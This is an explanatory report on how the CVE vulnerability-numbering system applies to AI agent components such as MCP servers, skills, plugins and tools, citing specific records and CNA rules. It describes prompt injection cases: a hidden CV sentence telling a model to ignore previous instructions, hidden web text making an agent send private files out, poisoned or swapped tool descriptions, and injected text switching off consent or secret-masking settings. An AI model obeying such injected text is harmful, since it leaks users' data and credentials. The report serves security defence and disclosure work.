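# Enumerating vulnerabilities in AI agent components

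## Vulnerability identifiers and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, usually over many steps. It might search a company's files, write and run code, or answer email. Developers usually assemble an agent from components, many of them written by people they don't know, and any component can have a security flaw. Vulnerability enumeration means giving each known flaw a public name and a short standard description, so that the person who found it, the supplier who has to fix it and the administrator who has to look for it know they are referring to the same flaw.

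Security teams have enumerated vulnerabilities in ordinary software for decades. The practice is harder to apply to AI agents because their components include both programs and plain-English instructions or documents. A model may act on this text even though no computer executes it as code.

### From first report to scanner alert

The standard identifiers for vulnerabilities come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. CNAs are organisations that the program authorises to assign identifiers within a stated scope. Many are suppliers who number the flaws in their own products; others are research groups, bug-bounty firms or national response teams.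 A CNA gives a vulnerability a CVE ID, made up of a year and a serial number, and publishes an accompanying record.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, whereas a CVE ID identifies one particular flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts a set of judgements about a flaw into a severity score from 0 to 10. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose staff add scores, product names and weakness types to bare CVE records, a process called enrichment.

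CVE-2025-49596 shows how these fit together. It concerns the MCP Inspector, a free tool from the AI company Anthropic for testing MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. The Inspector consists of a web page that the developer uses and a proxy, a small server on the developer's machine that starts other programs when it receives requests from the page. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check where requests came from. The security firm Tenable explained that it also listened on every network interface and accepted requests from any website. An attacker on the same network could therefore run commands on the developer's machine, as could a malicious web page that the developer opened while the Inspector was running. This kind of bug is older than AI agents, and exploiting it does not involve a language model.

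The timeline in Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* begins on 6 March 2025 with a request for a security contact. Tenable and Anthropic then spent almost three weeks discussing whose disclosure policy should apply, and Tenable sent the details on 26 March. According to Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, a second firm, Oligo Security, reported the vulnerability independently on 18 April, and Anthropic replied that another researcher had already reported it. Oligo's account is mostly about the attack through the browser, while Tenable's starts from the missing authentication. A reader who came across both might reasonably count two flaws, but the shared identifier shows that they describe the same one.

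GitHub, which hosts the Inspector's code and is itself a CNA, assigned the number. GCVE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), a public copy of the full record, dates the reservation of the ID to 6 June and its publication to the evening of 13 June, the day Anthropic confirmed the fix. The CVE rules oblige a CNA to name at least one affected product, to state the type or cause of the flaw, to describe it in prose and to link to at least one public reference. They only recommend naming the fixed version. GitHub supplied all of these:

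- **Product and versions:** "inspector", from the vendor "modelcontextprotocol", in every version below 0.14.1.
- **Weakness type:** CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function.
- **Severity:** 9.4 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0, which counts as critical.
- **Remedy:** an upgrade to version 0.14.1 or later.

The score reflects GitHub's judgment that the attack works over a network, needs no account or special conditions, and requires only passive involvement from the victim, such as opening a page. GitHub also rated the possible damage as high in every category, both on the attacked machine and on the systems around it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added its own assessment 21 minutes after publication. It reported no known exploitation and rated the attack as not automatable and its technical impact as total. NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025) shows GitHub's score and weakness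 type, and the space for NIST's own score is still empty. NIST now enriches fewer records than it used to, so such gaps are not rare.

Other databases then copied the record. CIRCL's *GHSA-7f8r-222p-6f5g* (2025) reproduces GitHub's separate advisory, which has its own identifier and credits Rémy Marot of Tenable with finding the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) is a machine-readable version. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) may be the most useful copy for a defender, because it lists the flaw under the exact name of the Inspector's package on npm, the public registry of JavaScript software. A dependency scanner compares the names and version numbers of a project's packages with such entries, and raises an alert if the project uses a version of the Inspector below 0.14.1.

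This matching depends on how complete and accurate the inventory is. Lumelsky points out that a developer may have one copy of the Inspector installed for the whole machine and others inside individual projects, so upgrading the first leaves the rest exposed. A network scanner instead tests the Inspector's behaviour by sending a request without the new session token, which only an unpatched copy answers. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes a check of this kind. It also reports 560 copies reachable from the open internet, though their versions were unknown and some may have been safe.

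### What an agent is made of

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) describes an agent as a loop in which software sends a prompt to a model, processes the output, for instance by calling a function the model selected, and puts the result into the next prompt. While running, the model learns about its task only through this prompt, also called its context. For a catalogue of flaws, it therefore matters who supplies each part of the agent, whether a computer executes it or the model reads it, and when the model reads it.

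| Part | Who usually supplies it | What it is | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An AI developer | Data: learned numerical weights | It does the reading |
| System prompt | The developer of the application | Text | Ahead of the rest of the context, on each call |
| Tool | The application's developer or a third party | Code, with a text description | The description before choosing a tool, the output after using it |
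| MCP server | Software vendors and open-source developers | Code, with text descriptions of its tools | As for tools, once the agent has connected |
| Skill | Anyone who can write instructions | Text, sometimes with scripts | In stages, as the task calls for it |
| Plugin | The maker of the host application or a third party | A package of code, text or both | Depends on the contents |
| Knowledge base | The organisation running the agent, often from other people's documents | Data, mostly text | When a search retrieves a passage |
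| Memory | The agent, from earlier work | Data, mostly text | When a later task calls it up |

The system prompt contains the model's standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful financial assistant". Tools are functions the model can call through the surrounding software. The model normally receives a tool's description and, after a call, the result, but not the code. An MCP server packages tools behind a common interface and can run on the user's machine or remotely. An attacker can plant instructions in the tool descriptions themselves, a technique called tool poisoning.

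Skills need more explanation because they look so little like software. According to Agent Skills' *What are skills*, a skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions for a type of task. Scripts and reference documents are optional. Google Cloud's *Agent skills* presents it as an advantage that skills require no coding experience. It is one, but it also means that more people can write instructions that steer an agent. The agent loads only the name and description at startup, and reads the instructions when a task matches the description. Anthropic adds a further level of files that the model opens only if needed. A reviewer who tries a skill once may therefore never see the agent open a file that contains a vulnerability.

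"Plugin", the least precise of these terms, can mean a single connector to an outside service or a bundle of several of the other parts. A knowledge base is a store of documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches this store when a question comes in and adds the most relevant passages to the context. Memory works in much the same way, except that the agent writes the notes itself and may base them on material from an outsider.

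### Prompt injection

Most of the table's rows end with the model reading text, which is where agents are characteristically weak. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as instructions. NIST distinguishes two forms by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who doesn't interact with the system directly but controls something it will read, such as a web page, an email or a document in the knowledge base. In this case, the user is often the victim.

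In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's software that uses a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, it has treated data in the CV as a command.

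Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that no equivalent defense exists for a language model, because the model doesn't separate instructions from data. A developer's instructions and a job candidate's CV, for example, reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token. He doubts that anyone will ever stop prompt injection completely.

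Developers mark each stretch of text with a role label, such as system, user or tool output, and train models to obey some roles over others. Labels and delimiters are useful, but they "do not create a hard security boundary" (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

The best evidence on why the labels fall short comes from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify a passage's label from a model's internal activity. Because the words were identical, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on that activity. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. If the label determined how the models represented the text, the classifier should have put the probability of "user"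 near zero. Instead, it was 76 to 88 percent in four open models, because the models were responding more to how the text sounded than to its label.

This internal confusion was also associated with obeying hidden commands. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command fixed and varied the wording around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2 percent of the time when the command registered least like user text and 70 percent when it registered most like it.

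However, the classifier work covers only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and whether larger ones behave the same way is an open question. Models can also resist some attacks. In a separate test with standard injections, all but one of the models complied no more than 2 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute that resistance to the models recognising familiar attacks, and they point to human testers who reach success rates near 100 percent against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, training will keep lowering the odds that any known attack succeeds without removing the underlying vulnerability. This is consistent with NIST's practical advice that designers may do best to assume that injection is possible wherever a model processes untrusted text, and to limit what the model can do.

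The process that dealt with the Inspector is hard to apply to these cases. For the Inspector, GitHub could name a product, a range of affected versions and a release that fixed the vulnerability. For the hidden sentence in the CV, it is hard even to identify the product. The CV is not software, the recruiter's application joined two texts as such applications routinely do, and the model's supplier has no release to offer that fixes the problem. A badly written skill is an intermediate case, because its author could delete the offending line, but it may contain nothing that a programmer would call a bug. Which flaws in these parts can the conventional process name?

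## Which agent flaws qualify for a CVE ID

The conventional process can assign CVE IDs to more agent flaws than its critics tend to assume. A CNA decides whether a flaw qualifies by applying the CVE Program's operational rules. Version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August 2026, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a rule that forbids CNAs from deciding by type of technology alone (4.2.3). It doesn't mention prompt injection, so CNAs must assess a misbehaving agent using tests that the program wrote for products in general.

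### The admission test

The program distinguishes between what CNAs must do and what they should or may do. Among the rules that matter most for agents, only the rule on type of technology and the ban on treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability are mandatory. The rest are recommendations or permissions, so two careful CNAs can reach opposite decisions about the same flaw without either breaking a rule.

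The definition of a vulnerability covers both weaknesses that someone can exploit in a product and conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, "explicit or implicit". Including implicit policies matters here because suppliers rarely write down everything an agent must not do. An email assistant's manual need not state that a stranger's message can't make the assistant forward the user's inbox, because any user would take that for granted.

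Other parts of the test are narrower. The definition requires an instance of a weakness in a particular product, so prompt injection as a technique can't have a CVE ID, just as SQL injection can't. CNAs also should not assign IDs for products that were never publicly available (4.2.10). The flaw behind the hidden-sentence attack described earlier could in principle receive a CVE ID if it were in CV-scoring software that a firm sells, but normally not if a company had built the same software for its own recruiters. Companies often assemble agents privately, with system prompts that outsiders can't see, so this rule probably excludes many agent flaws for a reason unrelated to AI. Flaws in products that exist only as hosted services do qualify, and CNAs must tag the records to show this.

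The flaw must also have a security impact (4.1.2), such as giving an attacker more access or making the target less available. A model that invents a court case misleads its user, but that error alone has no security impact.

Version 4.2.0 gives more guidance on default settings (4.1.3). Agents have many of these, such as which tools run without approval and which files the agent loads as instructions. CNAs should treat an insecure default as a vulnerability if it is surprising or poorly documented, or if it enables direct exploitation. They may exempt a default that is widely known and consistently documented. They should not treat a well-documented change by an authorised user as a vulnerability, such as a developer switching off every approval prompt. The program warns that decisions about defaults are likely to need judgment and may be disputed more often than most.

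Rule 4.1.6, which covers defenses widely known to be imperfect, is the hardest to apply to agents. A spam filter that lets one message through, for example, does not need a CVE ID. In version 4.0, which took effect in August 2024, the CVE Program told CNAs not to count "detection bypass attacks" as vulnerabilities unless, for example, a product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed to. The new wording covers exploit mitigations as well as detection, provided the technique is "inherently imperfect". A bypass can now count if, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the supplier's implementation has a specific vulnerability.

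Suppose a supplier advertises a filter that catches the phrase "ignore your previous instructions" in any language, and a researcher gets it past the filter in Welsh. Under version 4.0 the researcher had a good case, because the supplier had made a specific claim and the product fell short of it. Under version 4.2.0 the researcher would do better to show that the filter stops reading after the first few pages. Both versions introduce their exceptions with "for example", though, so a CNA could still accept the older argument. (The numbering has also shifted. Detection bypass was rule 4.1.7 in version 4.0, and 4.1.7 is now the rule on malicious code, which makes older commentary easy to misread.)

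The text of 4.1.6 supports two readings when applied to models themselves. Training a model to ignore injected commands looks like an inherently imperfect mitigation, which suggests that getting around it is not a vulnerability. But if models can't reliably separate instructions from data, one could call the same training "fundamentally ineffective" as a security boundary, and then the exception applies.

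Rules 4.1.7 and 4.1.8 cover intentional harm. CNAs must not count "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability, but they may count a product that somebody modified to become malicious, for instance by planting a backdoor or compromising a supplier.

Several rules favour assignment. CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix exists (4.2.7), so a flaw isn't disqualified because prompt injection has no cure. If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it "SHOULD err on the side of assignment" (4.4.3), because an ID lets people identify and discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus develops around such an issue, the program must consider updating its rules (4.4.4). Separate CVE Program guidance for researchers who find flaws with AI's help is slightly more restrictive, since CNAs should not assign an ID when the vulnerable installation is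 unsupported or has no meaningful security relevance in the real world.

### Six hypothetical flaws

The verdicts in this table are readings of the rules, not decisions that any CNA has made.

| Flaw | CVE ID? | Main rules | Left to the CNA's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An MCP server puts a file name into a shell command without checking it, so an attacker can add commands of their own | Yes | Definition, 4.2.3 | Very little |
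| A user talks a chatbot into writing something its developer trained it to refuse (a jailbreak) | Usually no | 4.1.2, 4.1.6 | Whether the developer's content rules are a security policy |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent send the user's files to a stranger | Often yes | Definition, 4.1.2, 4.1.6 | Which product has the weakness, and whether the attack merely beat an imperfect defense |
| Someone publishes a skill that steals passwords | No | 4.1.7 | Whether English instructions are "code" |
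| An attacker takes over a popular skill and adds password theft in an update | Possibly | 4.1.8 | Nearly everything, since CNAs "may" assign |
| An agent should ask before it runs code, but a crafted prompt makes it skip the question | Yes | Definition, 4.1.3 | Whether the user had turned the question off |

The jailbroken chatbot gives its user text but no additional access. If the same trick made it reveal another customer's order, the flaw would clearly have a security impact. The supplier also has some say, because other CNAs should agree when a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability (4.1.1). A developer that regards its chatbot's refusals as a security boundary could therefore bring a jailbreak into the CVE system largely on its own authority.

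In the case of the leaked files, the harm is obvious but the weakness is hard to locate, because the web page is not part of the product and the model behaved as models are known to behave. To assign an ID, the CNA has to find something the agent's supplier did or failed to do, such as letting the agent send files anywhere without asking.

The ban on assigning CVE IDs to malicious code has no exceptions, but it doesn't define "code", and a skill may contain only English. The sensible reading is that harmful instructions count as code here, since otherwise a malicious skill could qualify for a CVE ID just by using English instead of Python. A skill designed to steal passwords also has no weakness in the usual sense, because it works as its author intended, which is another argument against giving it a CVE ID.

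A hijacked skill may contain exactly the same sentences as one that was malicious from the start and still qualify for a CVE ID, because it used to be harmless. A defender who finds either skill on a company laptop needs to remove the same text. The CVE Program's distinction makes sense for conventional software, where a hijacked product has a known good version to return to. For skills, eligibility can depend more on a file's history than on its contents.

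### CVE records for prompt injection

CNAs assign CVE IDs to prompt injection flaws. The weakness type CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* listed 19 CVE records of this type in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL's list of the same name had 32 by early December.

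One of them is CVE-2026-96893, which GitLab, the maker of a software development platform, assigned to its own product on 13 October. In GCVE's copy of the record, GitLab says that a logged-in user could, under certain conditions, insert crafted content into an AI agent's instructions, which might lead to commands being attributed to other users. A GitLab employee found the flaw. The company listed three ranges of affected versions and a fixed release for each, so the record looks much like the one for the MCP Inspector.

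Amazon has assigned CVE IDs to flaws that are closer to the skipped consent question. Its Strands Agents Tools, a collection of ready-made tools for agents, includes one that runs Python code and should get a human's consent first. A crafted prompt could pass a setting named "non_interactive_mode" to this tool through a second tool, and the code would then run without consent. Amazon assigned this flaw CVE-2026-78379 in August 2026, scored it 9.2 out of 10 and fixed it in version 0.8.5. Two months later it assigned CVE-2026-115415, which CIRCL also lists, to a similar flaw in another tool, where a prompt could turn off the masking of secrets and expose the cloud credentials on the agent's machine.

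In both cases, injected text could change a setting that controlled a safeguard. A supplier can move such a setting out of the model's reach without making any model more resistant to injected text. This is also why rule 4.1.6 does not exclude these flaws. A filter will sometimes misjudge which inputs are dangerous, whereas a request for consent should appear every time.

Kiro Web, Amazon's hosted coding environment, is a harder case. According to Amazon's description in CIRCL's list, an outsider might have been able to run commands in a subscriber's environment by getting the agent to repeat crafted content back to the user. The attack depended on the model, and Amazon names DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, Qwen3-coder-next and two MiniMax models as examples. Amazon had already changed the service, so subscribers had nothing to install, but it still assigned CVE-2026-136267 on 25 November 2026. The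 record names Kiro Web as the affected product and gives a range of dates (18 May to 30 October) where a version range would normally go. A flaw can therefore qualify even if users have no patch to install and the attack depends on particular models, as long as a CNA can find the weakness in a product around the model.

Other CNAs have located that weakness in different places:

- **Theia, a code editor:** The Eclipse Foundation filed two records. Before version 1.71.0, Theia automatically loaded prompt templates from any project the user opened, and these could replace the agent's system prompt. It also put the names of files and folders into the prompt without separating them from instructions.
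- **LangAlpha and Vibe-Trading, two agents that read web pages:** VulnCheck, a security firm, blamed tools that would run any command the model produced, with no list of permitted commands and no human approval.
- **MoviePilot, a media program:** Its agent checked commands against a list of dangerous ones, but injected text could tell the model to set "confirm_dangerous" to true, which bypassed the check.

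MoviePilot illustrates the new wording of 4.1.6. A list of dangerous commands is an inherently imperfect defense, so finding a command missing from the list would probably not qualify for a CVE ID. A way to turn off the whole check, however, is a specific vulnerability in the implementation.

VulnCheck's reasoning about LangAlpha is easier to dispute. Many agents are designed to run commands, and some users choose to let them do it unsupervised. If a lack of approval is a weakness in itself, many agents are vulnerable by default. Another CNA might consider how clearly the supplier had documented the behaviour and decline to assign an ID. VulnCheck's position may still become the norm. The rules allow CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities as attitudes change (4.1.13). Their example is protocols that send data unencrypted, which were once considered normal.

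One CVE record comes close to describing a jailbreak. In November 2026, VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-126767 to REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, because a logged-in user could tell its chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its system prompt. VulnCheck rated the loss of confidentiality as low and noted that the prompt would help an attacker write better injections. This CNA treated that small security impact as enough for a CVE ID.

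The list is a poor measure of how common such flaws are. According to the notes on CWE-1427 in CIRCL's copy, a different type may suit jailbreaks and injections that arrive through third-party content, yet CNAs have filed several such injections under CWE-1427. The record for MCP Calculate Server has "Prompt Injection to RCE" in its title, but the bug is an ordinary one in which the server passed mathematical expressions to a Python function that executes text as code. Two more entries seem unrelated to language models. IBM's concerns an unsafe library call in its IBM i operating system, and Johnson Controls' concerns an installer that can load the wrong file. Both companies probably meant CWE-427, the type for programs that search for files in unsafe places, and typed an extra digit. CNAs may also have filed real prompt injections under other types, so the true number could be higher or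 lower than 32.

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a group of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Only 1.57 percent, or about 2,000, were relevant to AI. Roughly two-thirds of those concerned traditional vulnerabilities, like the one in the MCP Inspector.

### Guidance that has yet to appear

The program has known for some time that CNAs need more help with these decisions. It formed an AI working group in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which approves the rules, show that the group was drafting a document on the program's stance by early January 2025. Board members wanted to involve outsiders early, partly so that formal guidance would not come as a surprise.

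Two weeks later the group told the CVE Board about a survey in which its members had described cases where they would assign a CVE ID. The results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the minutes. CNAs in general are unlikely to agree more than these members, who had volunteered to work on the question. The group was also still deciding what words such as "model" and "system" should mean in CVE guidance.

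On 1 October 2025 the group presented the CVE Board with a draft playbook to clarify, for organisations that release products containing AI, when flaws in those products should receive CVE IDs. The playbook covered prompt injection and deserialization bugs, in which a program that loads a saved model can run code hidden in the file. The group emphasised that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which fits the records from Amazon and GitLab. Attendees discussed the need to distinguish vulnerabilities precisely from weaknesses and exploits. They also considered whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, but the minutes record no decision.

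Fourteen months later, it is unclear whether the program ever published the playbook. No public version is easy to find. The 4.2.0 rules do not mention it, and their revision history lists no change specific to AI. Unless the playbook has circulated privately, a CNA that receives its first report of a prompt injection can rely only on the general rules, its peers' advice and the existing records, some of which are mislabelled.

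### What "CVE does not cover AI agents" gets right

The CVE program's scope includes flaws in AI agents. Its rules forbid CNAs from excluding a flaw merely because it involves AI, and GitLab, Amazon, Microsoft and the Eclipse Foundation have all assigned CVE IDs to prompt injections in their own products. Zafran argues, however, that AI-specific problems lack CVE-style identifiers and that this makes them slower to fix once discovered.

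The CVE Program doesn't assign IDs to attack techniques, deliberately malicious components, or model behaviour that breaks no security policy. Its rules also discourage CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) from assigning IDs to flaws in agents that were never public. Whether models themselves qualify is disputed. NVIDIA, for example, argues that they don't fit the CVE system, except possibly those that someone has deliberately backdoored.

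Whether a public product that acts on injected text qualifies for a CVE ID depends on whether a CNA can identify something the supplier should have built differently. That test is reasonable for deciding who has to fix what. It is less useful to an administrator who wants to know whether a skill on a company laptop is dangerous, because the most dangerous skills are deliberately malicious, and a CNA must refuse to assign IDs to those.

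## MCP servers and plugins

MCP servers and plugins fit the CVE system better than most agent components, because many of them are programs with a name, a version number and a maintainer. But some failures have little to do with a server's own code. Its tool descriptions can contain harmful instructions, or change after the user has approved them. The fault can also lie in the protocol, or in the software development kits (SDKs) that implement it, and spread to the products built on them. An identifier for an ordinary bug can refer to a range of versions, but one for a tool description has to refer to a piece of text, and one for a protocol flaw has to refer to a design decision that many suppliers have implemented differently.

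A plugin that bundles a server with a skill can have all of these problems. The CVE rules recommend that a record identify the vulnerable component or function as well as the product, where readers need that detail. Readers usually need it for a bundle, because an administrator can't tell from the plugin's name alone which part to remove.

### Bugs in server code

Anthropic publishes an MCP server for Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. Two of its flaws are typical. The server put arguments from the agent into Git commands without checking them, so anyone who controlled an argument could add options and change what the command did (CVE-2025-68144). It also checked file paths incompletely, so even if an administrator had confined the server to one repository, a crafted path could give access to another (CVE-2025-68145). *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*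 (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) points out that an attacker could supply a malicious argument through prompt injection. The model would then deliver the attack, but the bug is in the server, and Anthropic could fix it without changing any model.

Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2025.12.17, but they have separate IDs. The CVE Program counts flaws separately if they are "Independently Fixable", meaning that a supplier can fix either one without fixing the other. Anthropic could have corrected the path check without changing how the arguments were handled. CNAs should assign different IDs to flaws that pass this test (4.2.11) and a single ID if they are uncertain (4.2.12).

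He and colleagues collected flaws of this kind by searching CVE records from January 2025 to February 2026 for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol". They found 119 records, of which 108 were valid and distinct. They dropped 72 because the descriptions did not clearly concern the protocol. "MCP" also appears in records about chip packaging, Linux drivers and industrial control systems. They excluded another 12 that mentioned the protocol only in passing or were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

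Of these 24 flaws, 11 were in servers, 8 in clients (the programs that connect an agent to servers) and 5 in SDKs. Command injection, path traversal and remote code execution accounted for 16. He and colleagues traced 18 to input that the software had not checked properly. They rated 21 as high or critical, but warn against comparing that share with the share in other software, because the sample is small and depends on what people chose to disclose. The dataset also can't show how common poisoned tool descriptions are, since it contains only flaws that CNAs had already accepted.

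In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) studied 222 public repositories of MCP servers written in Python. They ran two static analysers, which look for risky patterns in code without running it, and also used Cisco's MCP scanner on some repositories. They matched the findings to CWE types, and 191 of the repositories (86.0 percent) had at least one match.

Kumar and colleagues' figure is not the share of servers that would qualify for a CVE ID, because the matched code may not be exploitable. False alarms are a serious concern. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July 2026 study in which existing scanners labelled 96.89 percent of MCP servers risky and the researchers judged those signals unreliable. Kumar and colleagues also excluded the effects of prompt injection on the model, so their figure covers only conventional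 weaknesses.

A third measurement comes closer to what a catalogue would list. *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reports that researchers verified 253 vulnerabilities affecting 343 tools on 118 MCP servers. Some of the vulnerabilities must affect more than one tool, since there are fewer vulnerabilities than tools. A catalogue would have 343 entries if it listed each affected tool, and 118 if it listed each affected server. The CVE Program would probably assign about 253 IDs if the researchers separated vulnerabilities by the same test it uses. The 118 servers are only the affected ones, so these counts don't show how common vulnerabilities are among MCP servers in general.

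Even when a record is correct, its version numbers can mislead. Careful administrators "pin" a server by installing one exact version and keeping it. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, in tests by the security company Corelight, pinned MCP servers silently pulled in new versions of packages they depended on. A server can therefore become vulnerable while its own version number stays the same. The CVE ID would normally belong to the package with the bug, and CNAs must not treat the server's later update of that package as a new vulnerability (4.1.11).

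Some MCP servers will never have a safe version. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents have been installing deprecated servers that appeared in their training data, and that high-severity flaws in those servers are going unfixed. CNAs should still assign IDs to such flaws. If a record covers only products that no longer receive fixes, they must tag it "unsupported-when-assigned" (4.2.17.1). The sensible response to that tag is to remove the server.

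### Poisoned and altered tool descriptions

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification defines a tool by its name, a plain-language description, the parameters it accepts and a few optional fields. The client fetches these definitions from the server and passes them to the model. A poisoned description of a weather tool, for example, might include an instruction to read a private file first and include its contents in the request. The user sees only a weather tool, and its code may be ordinary. Because the model reads the available descriptions before choosing a tool, the instruction can influence it even if it never calls the weather tool.

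A tool's description can also become harmful after the user approves the server. The protocol lets a server announce that its list of tools has changed, and the client then fetches the list again. Honest suppliers need this to add features, but an attacker can abuse it in what security researchers call a rug pull, which Schneider explains in *Why MCP security is different*. The server first shows an innocent description and later replaces it with a harmful one. The client loads the new text without asking the user again, so the old approval covers instructions the user has never seen. Schneider cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients did not ask again when descriptions changed.

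The operator of a remote server can make the switch at any moment. With a local server, the attacker has to get a new version onto the user's machine or build a delay into the code. The remote operator may also not be the one the user approved. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm OX examined 15,465 public MCP servers listed in online indexes and found some on expired domains and no vetting by the marketplaces. Someone who registers an expired domain could send any tool descriptions they like to clients still configured to use it.

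In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers revised it so that a server's list of tools no longer varies from one connection to the next (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). A researcher who connects to a compliant server therefore has a better chance of seeing what its users see. The list can still change over time, though, and a malicious operator can ignore the rule.

An identifier for a poisoned description would need to be unusually specific. A tool's name is not enough, because under the Model Context Protocol specification names should be unique only within a single server. A remote server may also have no publicly visible version number. The entry would have to give the server's address, the tool's name and either the exact text of the description or a fingerprint computed from it. An attacker could change the fingerprint by altering one word. The CVE Program also bans IDs for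 malicious code, which would rule out many such entries anyway.

A CVE ID is easier to assign to the client. The client could store a fingerprint of each description the user approves and ask for approval again whenever the text changes. If it doesn't ask, that is a flaw its supplier can fix in a new release, much like the skipped consent questions in Amazon's tools. A CNA might decline to assign an ID if the supplier clearly documented that approval covers a server and all its future descriptions, but few users would expect that.

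Tools may also come with annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads data. The maintainers acknowledge in a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post that these hints may not describe a tool's behaviour faithfully, and they require clients to distrust the hints unless the server is trusted. Suppose a client skips its approval prompt because an unknown server labels a tool "read-only", and the tool then deletes the user's files. The server's label was false, but the client also broke a mandatory rule of the protocol, so a CNA has a clear weakness to name.

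Client developers could act on a record about the client, but an administrator deciding which servers to block would need a record about the poisoned text.

### Flaws inherited from the protocol

He and colleagues attribute three of their 24 vulnerabilities at least partly to the original protocol, which left several security requirements unspecified. Two of the three involve DNS rebinding, in which a malicious web page gets the browser to treat a server on the user's own machine as part of the page's own site, so the page can send the server commands. One of these two flaws was in the official TypeScript SDK (CVE-2025-66414), and products built on the affected versions could inherit it.

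Two rules determine whether an inherited flaw gets one CVE ID or many. Rule 4.2.13 applies when several products have the same flaw, and the result depends on whether they share the vulnerable code. Products that include the TypeScript SDK share its vulnerable code, so one ID covers the SDK and those products. Rule 4.2.14 applies when a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality or specification, and the result depends on whether there is a secure way to use it. The rules are easy to apply to DNS rebinding but much harder to apply to a disclosure that OX Security published in April 2026.

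### The OX Security disclosure

MCP clients often start a server on the same machine and exchange messages with it through its standard input and output, an arrangement called the stdio transport. To start the server, the SDK runs a command supplied by the developer. OX found that the SDK runs any command it receives. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run.

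This is harmless if the developer has written the command into the program. It becomes dangerous when a product lets someone else choose it, for instance through a settings page for adding servers. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several ways in which outsiders could do so:

- **Langflow**, an IBM-owned tool for building AI workflows, gave a session token to anyone who requested one. An attacker could then submit a server configuration without logging in.
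- **Letta**, a platform for building agents, offered only remote servers in its interface. The software behind the interface still accepted a local one if a logged-in user altered the request.
- **Flowise** allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. OX got past this by using a permitted program that can itself run other programs.
- **Windsurf**, a code editor, let its agent edit the list of MCP servers. Instructions hidden in a web page could make the agent add a malicious entry, which Windsurf launched without asking the user.

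OX also submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. This was a failure of vetting, not a flaw in the SDK, because anyone who runs a malicious program has already given it control.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls the behaviour a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in the protocol. It estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable and reports that the firm ran commands on six live platforms. The 150 million downloads measure how widely developers use the software, not how many products are vulnerable, because a product that always launches the same server doesn't let an attacker choose what it launches.

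Sources disagree on the number of CVE IDs. SoftwareSeni, a software company, counts 14. OX's own page announces "10 CVEs Issued (and counting)", but the ten products in its table have only nine different IDs, because CVE-2026-33224 appears for both Bisheng and Jaaz. SoftwareSeni gives Jaaz a different ID, CVE-2026-30616, which suggests that OX's table contains an error. SoftwareSeni also lists an ID for Flowise, which is missing from OX's table. Together, the two sources list 11 different IDs. OX lists three of the ten products as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT), and made more than 30 disclosures overall.

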